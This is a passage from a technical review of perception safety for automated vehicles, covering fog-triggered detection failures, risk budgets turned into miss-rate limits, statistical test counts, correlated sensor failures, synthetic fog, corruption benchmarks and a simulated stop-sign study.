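Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the reasoning with a real driving software stack in a simulator, using different braking settings and a lidar-based detector. The model predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused a collision in every run. The model underestimated the safe number of missed frames mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during them. The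 check covered only consecutive misses in one scenario, so the claim about scattered misses is still supported only by the mathematics.

The method requires components to exchange signals that a person can interpret, such as a distance or a list of objects. It does not work for driving systems built mainly from neural networks, because engineers cannot write a specification for the internal values these networks exchange.

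### Searching recordings for surprises

Experts and models both start from what people already know, whereas *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) searches recorded data for unknown conditions. The data came from a car with four roof-mounted lidars, driven mostly on European highways. The paper compares a neural network's output with labelled vehicles and counts each vehicle without a matching detection as a miss. It gives the amount of data as about twenty thousand instances in one place, and as 199,645 highway points and 863 urban points in another.

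Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. Theirs had seven variables: weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion (how much of the vehicle is hidden), truncation (whether part of it is cut off) and missed detection. The researchers filled in the tables by counting cases in a random 80% of the data. If u is a combination of causes and x an outcome, the entry is

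θ(x|u) = M(u, x) / M(u)

where M counts the training cases. For each case in the remaining 20%, they looked up how probable its outcome was. The p-value is the share of training cases with an outcome at least as improbable, and they counted values below 5% as rare. Because many cases tie, each one gets a range of p-values and can count as partly rare. They flagged a scene if rare cases made up more than 5% of it.

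This flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for the experts to examine by hand. In one run on missed detections, the experts suggested a new condition for 33 flagged scenes and found none for 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, in 20 scenes each. The researchers then changed the network, relearned its tables and counted the flagged scenes again:

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
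|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

A low p-value shows that an outcome was unlikely under the network's current tables, not that the detector did badly. Suppose the training data contain 900 fully visible cars, of which the detector missed 18, and 100 mostly hidden cars, of which it missed 60. If the detector misses a visible car in the test data, the p-value is at most 1.9% and the case counts as rare. If it misses a hidden car, the p-value is at least 5.8% and the case does not count as rare, because the tables already predict that miss. Detecting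 a hidden car is less likely than missing one, and its p-value lies between 1.8% and 5.9%, so this success mostly counts as rare. A frequent failure under a condition already in the network may therefore go unnoticed.

The p-value does not identify a cause either. A scene can stand out because of a condition missing from the network, a labelling mistake (the experts found these in eight scenes) or chance. A fall in flagged scenes after adding traffic density shows that the network fits the data better, but Adee and colleagues accept that a third, unrecorded variable could be responsible. They also tested traffic density on the same dataset that had suggested it, so confirming the result would need new recordings. The method cannot find a problem with fog if the dataset contains no fog.

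### Why fog alone is not the triggering condition

Suppose the fog-braking car's network detects a pedestrian once her contrast with the road reaches 0.05. In clear air, a pale coat has a contrast of 0.4, while a dark coat against wet asphalt has only 0.15. As before, contrast falls with distance d as e^(−βd), and β is 0.06 per metre when visibility is 50 metres. The network then detects the dark coat at ln(0.15/0.05)/0.06, or about 18 metres. The car needs 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h, so it can stop in time from the lower speed but not the higher one.

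| Visibility | Coat | Speed | Detected at | Distance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Dark | 50 km/h | 18 m | 23 m | Hits her at about 27 km/h |
| 50 m | Pale | 50 km/h | 35 m | 23 m | Stops |
| 50 m | Dark | 40 km/h | 18 m | 16 m | Stops |
| 100 m | Dark | 50 km/h | 37 m | 23 m | Stops |

Changing any one of the three settings prevents the collision. Distance also matters because the dangerous misses occur between 23 and 18 metres, when the car should already be braking. A list containing only "fog" could lead to a test with a pale dummy, which the car would pass.

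Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate conditions that change the sensor's input from those that determine whether a wrong action causes harm. Fog and the coat change the input, speed mainly affects the harm, and distance does both. On their definition, speed would be part of the hazardous scenario, not the triggering condition, but the test still has to include it.

### How fast combinations grow

The grids of Shahbeigi and colleagues contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. That total assumes that degradation occurs in only one group at a time. A car can have an old lens, a scratched windscreen and low light all at once, and crossing the five grids gives

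72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 80.6 million situations.

Testing all of the roughly 80 million combinations at one minute each would take about 153 years. Adding three levels of visibility, four distances, three kinds of clothing and five speeds multiplies the number of combinations by 180, to about 14.5 billion. Dependencies between factors reduce this number only a little. In the usage grid, they removed a quarter of the rows.

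Testers often settle for covering every pair of settings, which takes far fewer tests because each test contains many pairs. In the fog example, the three safe rows and a fourth test with 100 metres of visibility, a pale coat and 40 km/h would together contain every pair. The car would pass all four tests and still hit the pedestrian in the dark coat at 50 km/h. Covering every group of three settings would find this failure but could miss a failure that depends on four settings.

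### Can the list ever be complete?

None of these methods can prove that the list of failure conditions is complete. HAZOP and noise-factor lists cover only what the team thinks of, fault trees only what their designers include, and data searches only where the car has driven. Adee argues that for vehicles in an open environment, complete ignorance of some conditions "can never be completely disregarded", partly because the environment changes.

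Czarnecki and Kuwajima question whether safety requires a list of the conditions that cause failures. A network may miss an object because of the object's surroundings or an appearance that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, engineers might need an image that differs only in that respect, which may be impossible to make. They propose instead dividing the operating conditions into groups and measuring the error rate in each. This rate includes unexplained failures, provided the test data contain them in realistic proportions.

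That proviso is hard to meet for rare combinations such as a salt film, wet asphalt and oncoming headlights. Engineers also can't tell from a measured rate what to fix. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the cause helps with repairs and strengthens a safety case, and they still use lists of known conditions to choose the groups. It seems reasonable to use the lists to guide design and testing, and the measured rates to support the claim about risk.

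Coverage measures show how much of a list the evidence covers. Zendel and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, checked five stereo-vision datasets against a tailored version of their checklist and listed the test cases that all five lacked. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) suggests labelling fleet recordings by driving behaviour and operating conditions to compute similar scores, but leaves this for future work. Any such score measures coverage of the list, not of conditions on the road, so test data could cover all 22 factors in the camera example without containing a single foggy image.

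A covered entry may also rest on very little data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector that met a limit on wrong detections in one condition, such as clear weather, still met it in another, such as rain. The validation part of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has only 24 daytime rain scenes of about 20 seconds each, and frames within a scene are too alike to count as separate evidence. When they counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of their 240 comparisons were conclusive.

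Field discovery can reveal combinations that were never on the list. Engineers can also apply the Good–Turing estimate to the results to get a rough idea of how many remain. If they have sorted 400 missed pedestrians by cause, and 12 causes have appeared only once, the chance that the next miss has a new cause is about 12/400, or 3%. The estimate holds only while the cars drive in similar conditions, so it is of little use for the first winter in a new country.

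It also depends on the car recording its misses, but a pedestrian the network never detects leaves no entry in the object list. Engineers have to look for indirect signs, such as a driver braking hard for no recorded reason or a pedestrian who first appears in the list at 15 metres. Misses that leave no such sign are not counted, so the estimate comes from an incomplete sample.

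## Setting an error target and counting the tests needed to meet it

Engineers who know that fog can hide a pedestrian still have to determine how often the network may miss one. To do this, they convert the acceptance criterion into a limit on the network's errors in fog. They then work out how many tests would show that the network stays within that limit.

### From collisions per hour to misses in fog

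BMW had to make this conversion for its first level 3 system, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They complain that ISO 21448 suggests such a conversion at this level of automation but is vague about how to do it. Their numbers only illustrate the method, so they can't be used to judge how safe the BMW is.

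The method starts with human drivers. If a billion hours of manual driving lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, the human rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the automated system has to beat it by a chosen safety factor. Engineers divide the total among hazard scenarios. For short-lived scenarios, they use

injury rate = rate of the scenario × P(system fails) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding events have happened. In one example, a stopped vehicle blocks part of the lane once every 50 hours, the car always hits it if the system fails, and one collision in ten is fatal. A budget of one death per billion hours then allows the system to fail once in two million such scenarios.

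The same steps work for the fog-braking car, here with invented figures. Its manufacturer accepts 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour from failures to brake for pedestrians, and gives half of this budget to fog and half to clear weather. Encounters that need braking occur 10⁻³ times per hour, and 1% of them happen in fog. The allowed probability of a miss in a fog encounter is then

5 × 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁵ = 0.005

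or one in 200. A miss here means that the network detects the pedestrian too late for the car to stop. The example assumes that the driver does not brake either and that every miss ends in a collision.

| | Fog | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Collision budget per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Encounters per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Allowed probability of a miss | 0.005 | about 0.00005 |
| Encounters needed without a miss | about 600 | about 59,000 |

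The limit for fog is looser only because fog is rare. The two conditions have equal risk budgets, but clear-weather encounters are 99 times as common, so each may carry only 1/99 of the risk of an encounter in fog. If pedestrians step out equally often in both conditions, an hour in fog would be 99 times as dangerous as an hour in clear weather. A customer in a valley where 10% of encounters happen in fog would face more than five times the accepted risk.

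The manufacturer could instead require the same miss probability, 0.0001, in both conditions, which would give fog only 1% of the budget. Both splits meet the total for the average customer, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice between them in the safety case. A runtime monitor that slows the car in thick fog could also provide part of the risk reduction.

### From encounters to single images

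Tests of a detector usually count errors in single images, so the limit needs one more conversion. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for the part of the safety case that connects the vehicle's risk to the perception component. The template treats the total probability of a crash caused by misperception as a budget, giving each hazardous scenario a share and reserving the remainder for scenarios the analysts missed. The shares add up only if the scenarios do not overlap, so analysts list any overlap as a separate scenario.

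Within each scenario, the bound is a product:

crash rate × misperception rate × exposure

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is the chance that the scenario contains a dangerous pattern of errors, and the crash rate is the chance that such a pattern ends in a crash. Analysts then split the misperception rate by conditions that affect only perception, such as lighting or weather (fog versus clear, for example). They measure the rate in each condition, multiply it by how common the condition is, and add the results.

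The error rate allowed per image depends heavily on whether errors occur together. The fog-braking car takes about 24 images of a pedestrian between 40 metres and the point where it must brake. Suppose an encounter counts as a miss only if the network fails in all 24. If the failures are independent, the network could fail in 80% of images and still meet the limit, because 0.8²⁴ is about 0.005. If all 24 images succeed or fail together, it can fail in only 0.5% of them.

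Salay and colleagues worked through the template for a car with a lidar-based detector approaching a stopped car. The tracker keeps an object alive until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and the analysts counted any 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames as dangerous. Their test data, from clear summer days, gave these results:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
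| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on dangerous patterns | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving in this analysis, yet they contribute almost 90% of the combined bound of about 10⁻⁴. Their bound is high because it is based on only 67 frames, three of them misses, not because the detector did worse in them. Without the margin for sampling error, the final figure for crowded scenes would be about 10⁻⁷, roughly 20,000 times lower. Collecting more crowded frames could therefore improve the safety case more than a better detector would. The same is likely true of fog, since most datasets contain few recordings of it.

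Multiplying by exposure gives a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second, rather than each hour, which corresponds to roughly one collision every 126 hours. This upper bound is deliberately cautious. For instance, it assumes that there is a stopped car at every intersection and that every dangerous pattern causes a crash.

However, the calculation is not cautious in treating misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, where one miss probably means the detector will keep missing. If the detector kept missing just one stopped car in a thousand, dangerous patterns would occur in at least 0.1% of approaches, ten times the combined bound.

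Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid the assumption by measuring the whole pattern in test recordings. Their limit applies to

rate of the pattern = P(pattern in these conditions) × rate of these conditions

where "these conditions" could be a stationary car ahead in fog. In their simulated car, the pattern to limit would be 24 or more missed frames within any 56 consecutive frames. Engineers add the rates for all groups of conditions and compare the sum with the acceptance criterion. They can set separate limits for minor and severe collisions. The drawback is that each recorded approach now counts as one trial, however many frames it contains.

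### Counting encounters without a miss

Suppose the network's true miss probability in fog is p, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of completing n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers choose n so that a network exactly at the limit would get through all the tests no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

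n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.005, n is 598. With the clear-weather limit of about 0.00005, n is about 59,000. For small p, the formula is close to n = 3/p, so a limit 99 times as strict requires 99 times as many tests.

The 5% limits the chance that a bad network passes, but a good network can easily fail the same test. If the true miss probability is 0.001, a fifth of the maximum allowed, the network has a 55% chance of completing 598 encounters without a miss. The manufacturer could allow one miss, which raises the number of encounters to about 950, but it must decide this before testing if it wants to claim 95% confidence.

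The small number for fog also understates the effort required. At 10⁻⁵ fog encounters per hour, collecting 598 of them in ordinary driving would take about 60 million hours. Collecting the 59,000 clear-weather encounters would take just as long, because both conditions have the same hourly budget. Fog testing takes less effort only if engineers can stage the encounters, and then they have to show that the staged fog resembles real fog.

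### When 600 tests are worth far fewer

A camera recording 20 images per second produces 600 images in half a minute. If they show one pedestrian in one bank of fog, they amount to little more than a single encounter. Survey statisticians have a rough formula for the effective number of independent observations in such clustered data:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between them. With 24 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, 600 images provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. Separate encounters can also be too alike. If a team runs 600 trials in one evening with the same dummy and the same fog machine, the trials provide little evidence about other pedestrians or other fog.

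Selective sampling can make even independent encounters misleading. Suppose the network never misses in thin fog but misses 5% of pedestrians in thick fog, and a fifth of real fog encounters are in thick fog. Its overall miss probability is 1%, twice the limit. A representative set of 600 encounters would include 120 in thick fog, and the network would almost certainly fail. If the team tests mostly in thin fog and only 12 of the 600 encounters are in thick fog, the network has a 54% chance of passing.

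Werling and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing the settings for staged encounters at random from a distribution fitted to fleet data. This helps only if the fleet has driven in enough fog. Engineers may also deliberately test more in thick fog, provided they calculate a separate rate for it and weight the rates by how common each kind of fog is.

The test count also applies to only one version of the network, because a retrained one may miss pedestrians that the old one detected. Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data in track experiments so that engineers can run later software on it without repeating the drive. But the recordings lose their value as evidence once developers have used them to tune the network, so Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to them. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even with fresh data. A network exactly at the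 limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

### What shared causes do to redundancy

Estimating each sensor's miss rate separately can reduce the number of tests needed, but only by assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, in which the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Combining the estimated miss rates gives a system failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times as much data.

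Suppose the fog-braking car gets a radar and brakes if either sensor detects the pedestrian. The camera misses 5% of fog encounters and the radar misses 2%. These rates are invented too. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss in

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

or 0.1% of encounters, a fifth of the limit. But a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van is hard for both sensors to detect. If the radar also fails in 10% of the camera's misses, the joint rate is

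0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5%, exactly the limit. The radar's overall miss rate can still be 2%, so separate tests of the two sensors would not reveal the difference.

Checking for independence cancels most of the reduction in the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that the radar fails in no more than 2% of the camera's misses, engineers would need 149 camera misses, with the radar detecting the pedestrian every time. Since the camera misses the pedestrian in 5% of encounters, that takes about 3,000 encounters. Testing both sensors together against a limit of 0.1% also takes about 3,000.

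Werling and colleagues allow for the possibility that sensor failures are not fully independent. They use sensors that work on different physical principles and train each sensor's network on separate data. They also estimate performance within each scenario, because some scenarios are hard for more than one sensor. Radar and lidar, for example, can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Where engineers can identify a shared cause of failure, they split the test data by that cause and estimate the failure rates again. They also consider shared causes that affect more than the sensors. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances.

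These measures work for recognised causes. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that having so few failures makes it hard to estimate how strongly they depend on each other. In their three-sensor example, an unrecognised cause that disabled two sensors once in 10,000 encounters would make the system about ten times worse than calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

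### Can such numbers carry a safety claim?

One practical argument for numerical targets, made by Werling and colleagues, is that even approximate calculations lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative assessment. In their partially blocked lane example, the first simulation gave a rate of severe injuries several times higher than the budget for the whole system. Most of the risk came from the car's own speed, so they limited how much faster it could go than traffic in the neighbouring lane. Such a comparison can be useful even if the absolute figures are wrong.

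A claim that the car is safe enough depends on the absolute figures, and errors in those figures multiply together. If the manufacturer of the fog-braking car underestimates the number of encounters and the share in fog by a factor of three each, the fog risk could be nine times its budget even though the network passed all 598 tests.

The calculation can also leave out whole categories of failure. Werling and colleagues note that no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted, so their risk figure covers performance weaknesses but not software bugs. For scenarios missing from the hazard analysis, Salay and colleagues suggest using a catalogue that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and basing the remainder on the other 0.6%. But those crashes happened to human drivers, and a network can fail in situations that people handle easily, which may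 be rare in crash records. In their own case study, Salay and colleagues leave the remainder as an unknown.

Bayesian methods treat the miss probability itself as uncertain and update a starting belief as results come in. Werling and colleagues start with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, which leads to the estimate

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

After 598 fog encounters without a miss, the estimate is 1/600, or about 0.0017. This is an average over the possible values, so a target is easier to meet with it than with a 95% bound. Only 198 encounters without a miss would bring the average down to 0.005, but there would still be a 37% chance that the true value was higher. To have a 95% probability that the value is below 0.005, the manufacturer needs 597 encounters without a miss, one fewer than before. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a safety case reports the average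 or the 95% bound.

The starting belief can save more tests but is more open to dispute. A manufacturer could count 400 successful encounters with the previous network as prior evidence and run only about 200 new ones. This treats the old results as if the new network had produced them, but after retraining, the network might fail some encounters that the previous one handled.

Qualitative approaches set requirements for the development process instead of the result. ISO 26262 assigns an integrity level based on how severe a hazard is, how often the hazardous situation arises and whether people can control it. Higher levels require more rigorous development and testing. Experience with past projects supports these methods for conventional software, but there is much less experience with learned components. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not yet vary its methods by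 integrity level.

Another approach, common in British safety law, is to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This keeps a manufacturer from ending its safety improvements as soon as it meets a numerical target. But the best practicable network may still miss too many pedestrians, so the approach also needs an upper limit on risk.

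Giving failed numerical tests more weight than passed ones seems most defensible. If a network misses 12 of 600 pedestrians in representative fog, its miss rate is about four times the limit, and good development practice does not change that. If it misses none, the claim that it meets the limit still depends on whether the encounters were independent and representative, and whether the budget used to set the limit was right.

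## Testing a component on degraded inputs

The limit of one late detection in 200 fog encounters applies to real fog, which is rarely present when a team needs to test. Most published tests therefore use artificial fog, and the claims their results can support depend on how the testers made the fog.

### Where the degraded data come from

Engineers can get degraded inputs in four ways. They can edit recordings made in clear weather, a method they call synthetic corruption. They can render the whole scene in a simulator, including the fog and the camera. They can put a real camera in a weather chamber, which is a hall with machines that make fog and rain. Or they can go out and record on foggy days.

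| Source | What engineers control | What is realistic | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | Type and severity, with the scene and labels unchanged | Streets, people and traffic | One network copes better with this corruption than another |
| Simulation | Everything, including speed and rare combinations | Distances and, with a good vehicle model, braking | Which combinations deserve a physical test |
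| Weather chamber | Visibility, lighting and the dummy's position | Water droplets, lens and image sensor | How this camera's detection distance changes with visibility |
| Real recordings | Little beyond route and time | Everything, in the places recorded | The miss rate in similar fog |

Test chambers can produce real fog, but its density changes during a test. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes a chamber in which nozzles spray fine droplets until visibility falls to 10 metres. The droplets then evaporate, and visibility rises past 300 metres in about ten minutes. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) tested radar and lidar on a pedestrian dummy, and a nominal visibility of 20 metres varied between 17 and 23 metres. A dummy 20 metres away would keep 3% of its contrast when visibility is 17 metres and 7% when it is 23, so testers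 need to log the visibility with every image.

Chambers are also short. The one described in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) is 30 metres long, so a pedestrian 40 metres from the camera does not fit. Testers could place the pedestrian at 20 metres and halve the visibility from 50 metres to 25, which would reduce contrast by the same proportion, but the pedestrian would look twice as tall to the camera and be easier to detect.

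Real recordings seldom include a visibility measurement, which *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives as a reason for using synthetic fog, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres. Streets also tend to be emptier in fog, as Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. The real fog set they assembled has 1,140 images with 3,362 labelled objects, while their clear-weather training set has 270,000 images.

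### Fog in one pixel

The usual way to add fog to a clear image is a formula known as Koschmieder's law:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the pixel's value in clear air and I is its value in fog. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera from distance d. As before, β is the density of the fog, roughly 3 divided by the visibility in metres.

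Take a pixel on the dark coat of a pedestrian 40 metres away, with a clear-air value of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At 50 metres' visibility, t is about 0.09. In over 2,000 real foggy images, Mohamed and Huang found average atmospheric light between about 0.64 and 0.86, so 0.75 is a reasonable value for A. The coat pixel becomes

0.10 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.91 ≈ 0.69

A road pixel beside it, at the same distance, goes from 0.25 in clear air to about 0.705. In an ordinary 256-level image file, the difference between the coat and the road falls from 38 levels to 3 or 4.

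The program must repeat this for every pixel, so it needs a distance for each one. Mohamed and Huang estimate distances from the image with a neural network whose average error was 15% on a standard test. An error of that size at 40 metres would put t between 6% and 13%, so the synthetic fog around one pedestrian can be noticeably thinner or thicker than labelled.

### Designing a perturbation test

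Hoss and colleagues use a definition of testing with four parts: a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference. For the fog-braking car, the criterion could be that the network detects the pedestrian too late in at most 0.5% of encounters. The metric is the share of late detections, and the scenario is a pedestrian ahead at a given speed and visibility. The reference is the set of labels from the clear images, which stay valid because adding fog does not change the pedestrian's position.

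The engineers then choose a severity scale. Many benchmarks number their levels from 1 to 5, but an assessor cannot tell from "level 3" whether the fog lies inside the operational design domain. A fog scale in metres of visibility avoids this problem. The scale could be the share of the lens covered for dirt, the length of the smear in pixels for motion blur, and the spread in grey levels for electronic noise. The grids of Shahbeigi and colleagues include "low" and "high" lens scratches, which would need a similar measure before anyone could test against them.

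Next, the engineers run the network on each clear recording and its foggy copies, and compare the results pair by pair, because totals alone don't show which approaches changed. Suppose the network is late in 4 approaches in clear air and 10 in fog. If those 10 include the original 4, fog added 6 failures. If they are 10 different approaches, fog added 10 failures, and the network also detected 4 pedestrians in time in fog that it had detected late in clear air. This suggests that many of its detections are close to the threshold. The test set also needs foggy scenes without a pedestrian, or a network that reports people everywhere would pass.

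The images are worth checking to confirm that the program changed them. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same camera score, 38.78, for one tool's simulated snow, fog, strong light and blur. The tool probably altered only the lidar data.

The results belong on a curve of errors against severity. Here are invented counts for 1,000 approaches, 200 of them towards people in dark coats:

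| Visibility | Late detections, all 1,000 | Late detections, 200 dark coats |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0 | 0 |
| 200 m | 1 | 1 |
| 100 m | 3 | 3 |
| 75 m | 12 | 11 |
| 50 m | 61 | 54 |

At 100 metres the overall rate is 0.3%, within the limit, but the rate for dark coats is 1.5%. Both figures still need the margins for sampling error from the previous section. Late detections increase fivefold between 75 and 50 metres, so the team should add levels there to find where the rate starts to rise sharply. They should also report the tail of the detection distances, because the average could be 38 metres even if the network first detects one pedestrian in a hundred at 15 metres.

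### Why average precision can hide a dangerous loss

Most published benchmarks report average precision (AP) instead of late detections. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold lets it find more of the real objects but makes a smaller share of its detections correct. AP summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds in one number, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

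Average precision (AP) uses confidence scores only to rank detections. Suppose fog multiplies every score by 0.6. The ranking stays the same, so AP does not change. But a car that ignores detections scored below 0.5 now also ignores objects that scored between 0.5 and 0.83 in clear air.

AP also gives every labelled object the same weight. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and only 20 are close and in the car's path, the network could stop detecting 15 of those 20 and find just 1.5% fewer pedestrians overall. AP does not distinguish 15 scattered misses from 15 in a row either.

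Position errors can also go unmeasured. Many benchmarks accept a detection if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A box around a car 1.8 metres wide can sit 0.6 metres too far to one side and still count as correct, though an error of that size matters to a planner about to steer past the car.

For braking, a better measure is the distance from which the network detects the pedestrian and keeps detecting her, minus the distance the car needs to stop. Two other useful measures are the longest run of missed detections on the approach and the number of false brakings per hour. For steering, engineers can measure the sideways error in metres at the point where the car must start to turn. They can also feed the recorded object lists to the planner and see what it does. Hoss and colleagues report that UL 4600 requires at least false-negative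 and false-positive rates to support a perception claim, and leaves further metrics to the manufacturer.

### Corruption benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*DRIVE-C* (2026), a benchmark for cameras, applies 12 types of corruption at five severities to real driving footage. *MSC-Bench* (2025) covers cameras and lidar with 16 types. Some of these corruptions affect both sensors at once, such as a dead camera combined with lidar crosstalk, which is useful for checking whether one sensor backs up the other.

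Fusing camera and lidar data does not guarantee that a detector will keep working when one sensor degrades. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a substantial loss of performance in existing fused detectors when either sensor's data are missing or corrupted, and proposes a module to reduce it. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), every model tested lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar than from corrupted images. The networks had evidently learned to rely more on lidar, so a working camera may not compensate when the lidar data are corrupted.

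*MambaFusion* (2026) reports results for its own fused detector on nuScenes-C, which has 20 types of corruption. The detector's mAP falls from 74.9 on clean data to an average of 68.5 on corrupted data, a relative loss of 8.55%. RoboFusion, an earlier detector, scores 4.6 points lower on the corrupted data but loses nearly the same share of its clean score, 8.58%, so the new detector is better overall but hardly more robust. The average is also little guide to performance under any one condition. It would be the same if fog lowered mAP by 52 points and each of the other 19 types lowered it by 4.

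Training on the corruptions used in a benchmark can inflate the score. *SARFusion* (2026) criticises many robust fusion methods for concentrating on predefined corruptions. A network trained on the benchmark's synthetic fog may have learned to recognise the fog generated by that particular program. The multi-modal decoupling paper avoids this in its main tests by training every model on clean data only. A safety case that cites a benchmark score should state whether the network was trained on the corruption being tested.

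### A stop sign in simulated bad weather

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measures detection against stopping distance. Its authors work at or with NIST, the US standards and measurement institute. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and five object detectors process each camera image. All five were pretrained on the same general collection of photographs.

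Each of the five detectors gives a probability that the image contains a stop sign. The researchers set any value below 0.20 to zero and average the five values. To pass, the average must reach 0.75 before the car is within 25.55 metres of the sign, and then stay at or above 0.75. The car needs that distance to stop comfortably on a dry road. The researchers also calculate the standard deviation of the five values as an indicator of disagreement between the detectors.

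The first set of experiments combines three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four views of the sign. In one view the sign is fully visible, and in the others an ambulance or a fire engine interferes with it. That makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios uses more extreme weather and adds altered signs and obstacles such as trees. Fog and a low sun affected the detectors more than any other weather setting.

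In clear weather with the sign in full view, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. The study describes several failures in detail:

| Weather | Sign | Average reaches 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Partly behind an ambulance | 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain at night | Partly behind an ambulance | 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain by day | Partly behind an ambulance | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | Partly behind an ambulance | 11–12 m |
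| Thick fog, low sun | Altered colour and texture | 11–12 m |

Each of these distances is only about half of what the car needs. But most of the delay occurred with the ambulance alone in perfect weather, and the bad weather added only one or two metres. These cases are therefore much stronger evidence about hidden signs than about fog.

The night-time rain case also shows why the average has to stay above the threshold. The average climbed to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later before recovering, so a planner that had started to brake might have stopped.

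The thresholds also affect the distances. If one detector reports nothing, the other four must average 0.94 to bring the average across all five to 0.75, so one weak detector can delay the point at which the group reaches the threshold. The researchers say they chose 0.75 for this scenario and do not offer it as a general safety limit. The stopping distance, by contrast, makes the test more lenient, because they use the dry-road figure in all weather. By their formula, a car on wet asphalt could need about 51 metres to stop, so a heavy-rain scenario could pass the test even though the real car would run past the sign.

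The next two runs used a real car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 25 mph, the average was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. The standard deviation was tiny because all five detectors missed the sign together, so low disagreement is reassuring only when the average is high. At 10 mph, the average stayed above 0.75 from 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and then recovered.

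The study mentions no fog or rain in either run, so the runs support its simulated results for hidden signs but not for weather. CARLA also sets fog as a percentage, which is not directly comparable to 50 metres of visibility on a road. The manufacturer of the fog-braking car could use the study to decide what to test, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van in fog at dusk, but could not take a miss rate from it.

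### What a formal proof covers

A perturbation test checks a few chosen severities, and the network could fail at one in between. Formal verification closes these gaps with a mathematical proof. For brightness, the statement might be

for every b from −0.1 to 0.1, the network detects the pedestrian in x + b

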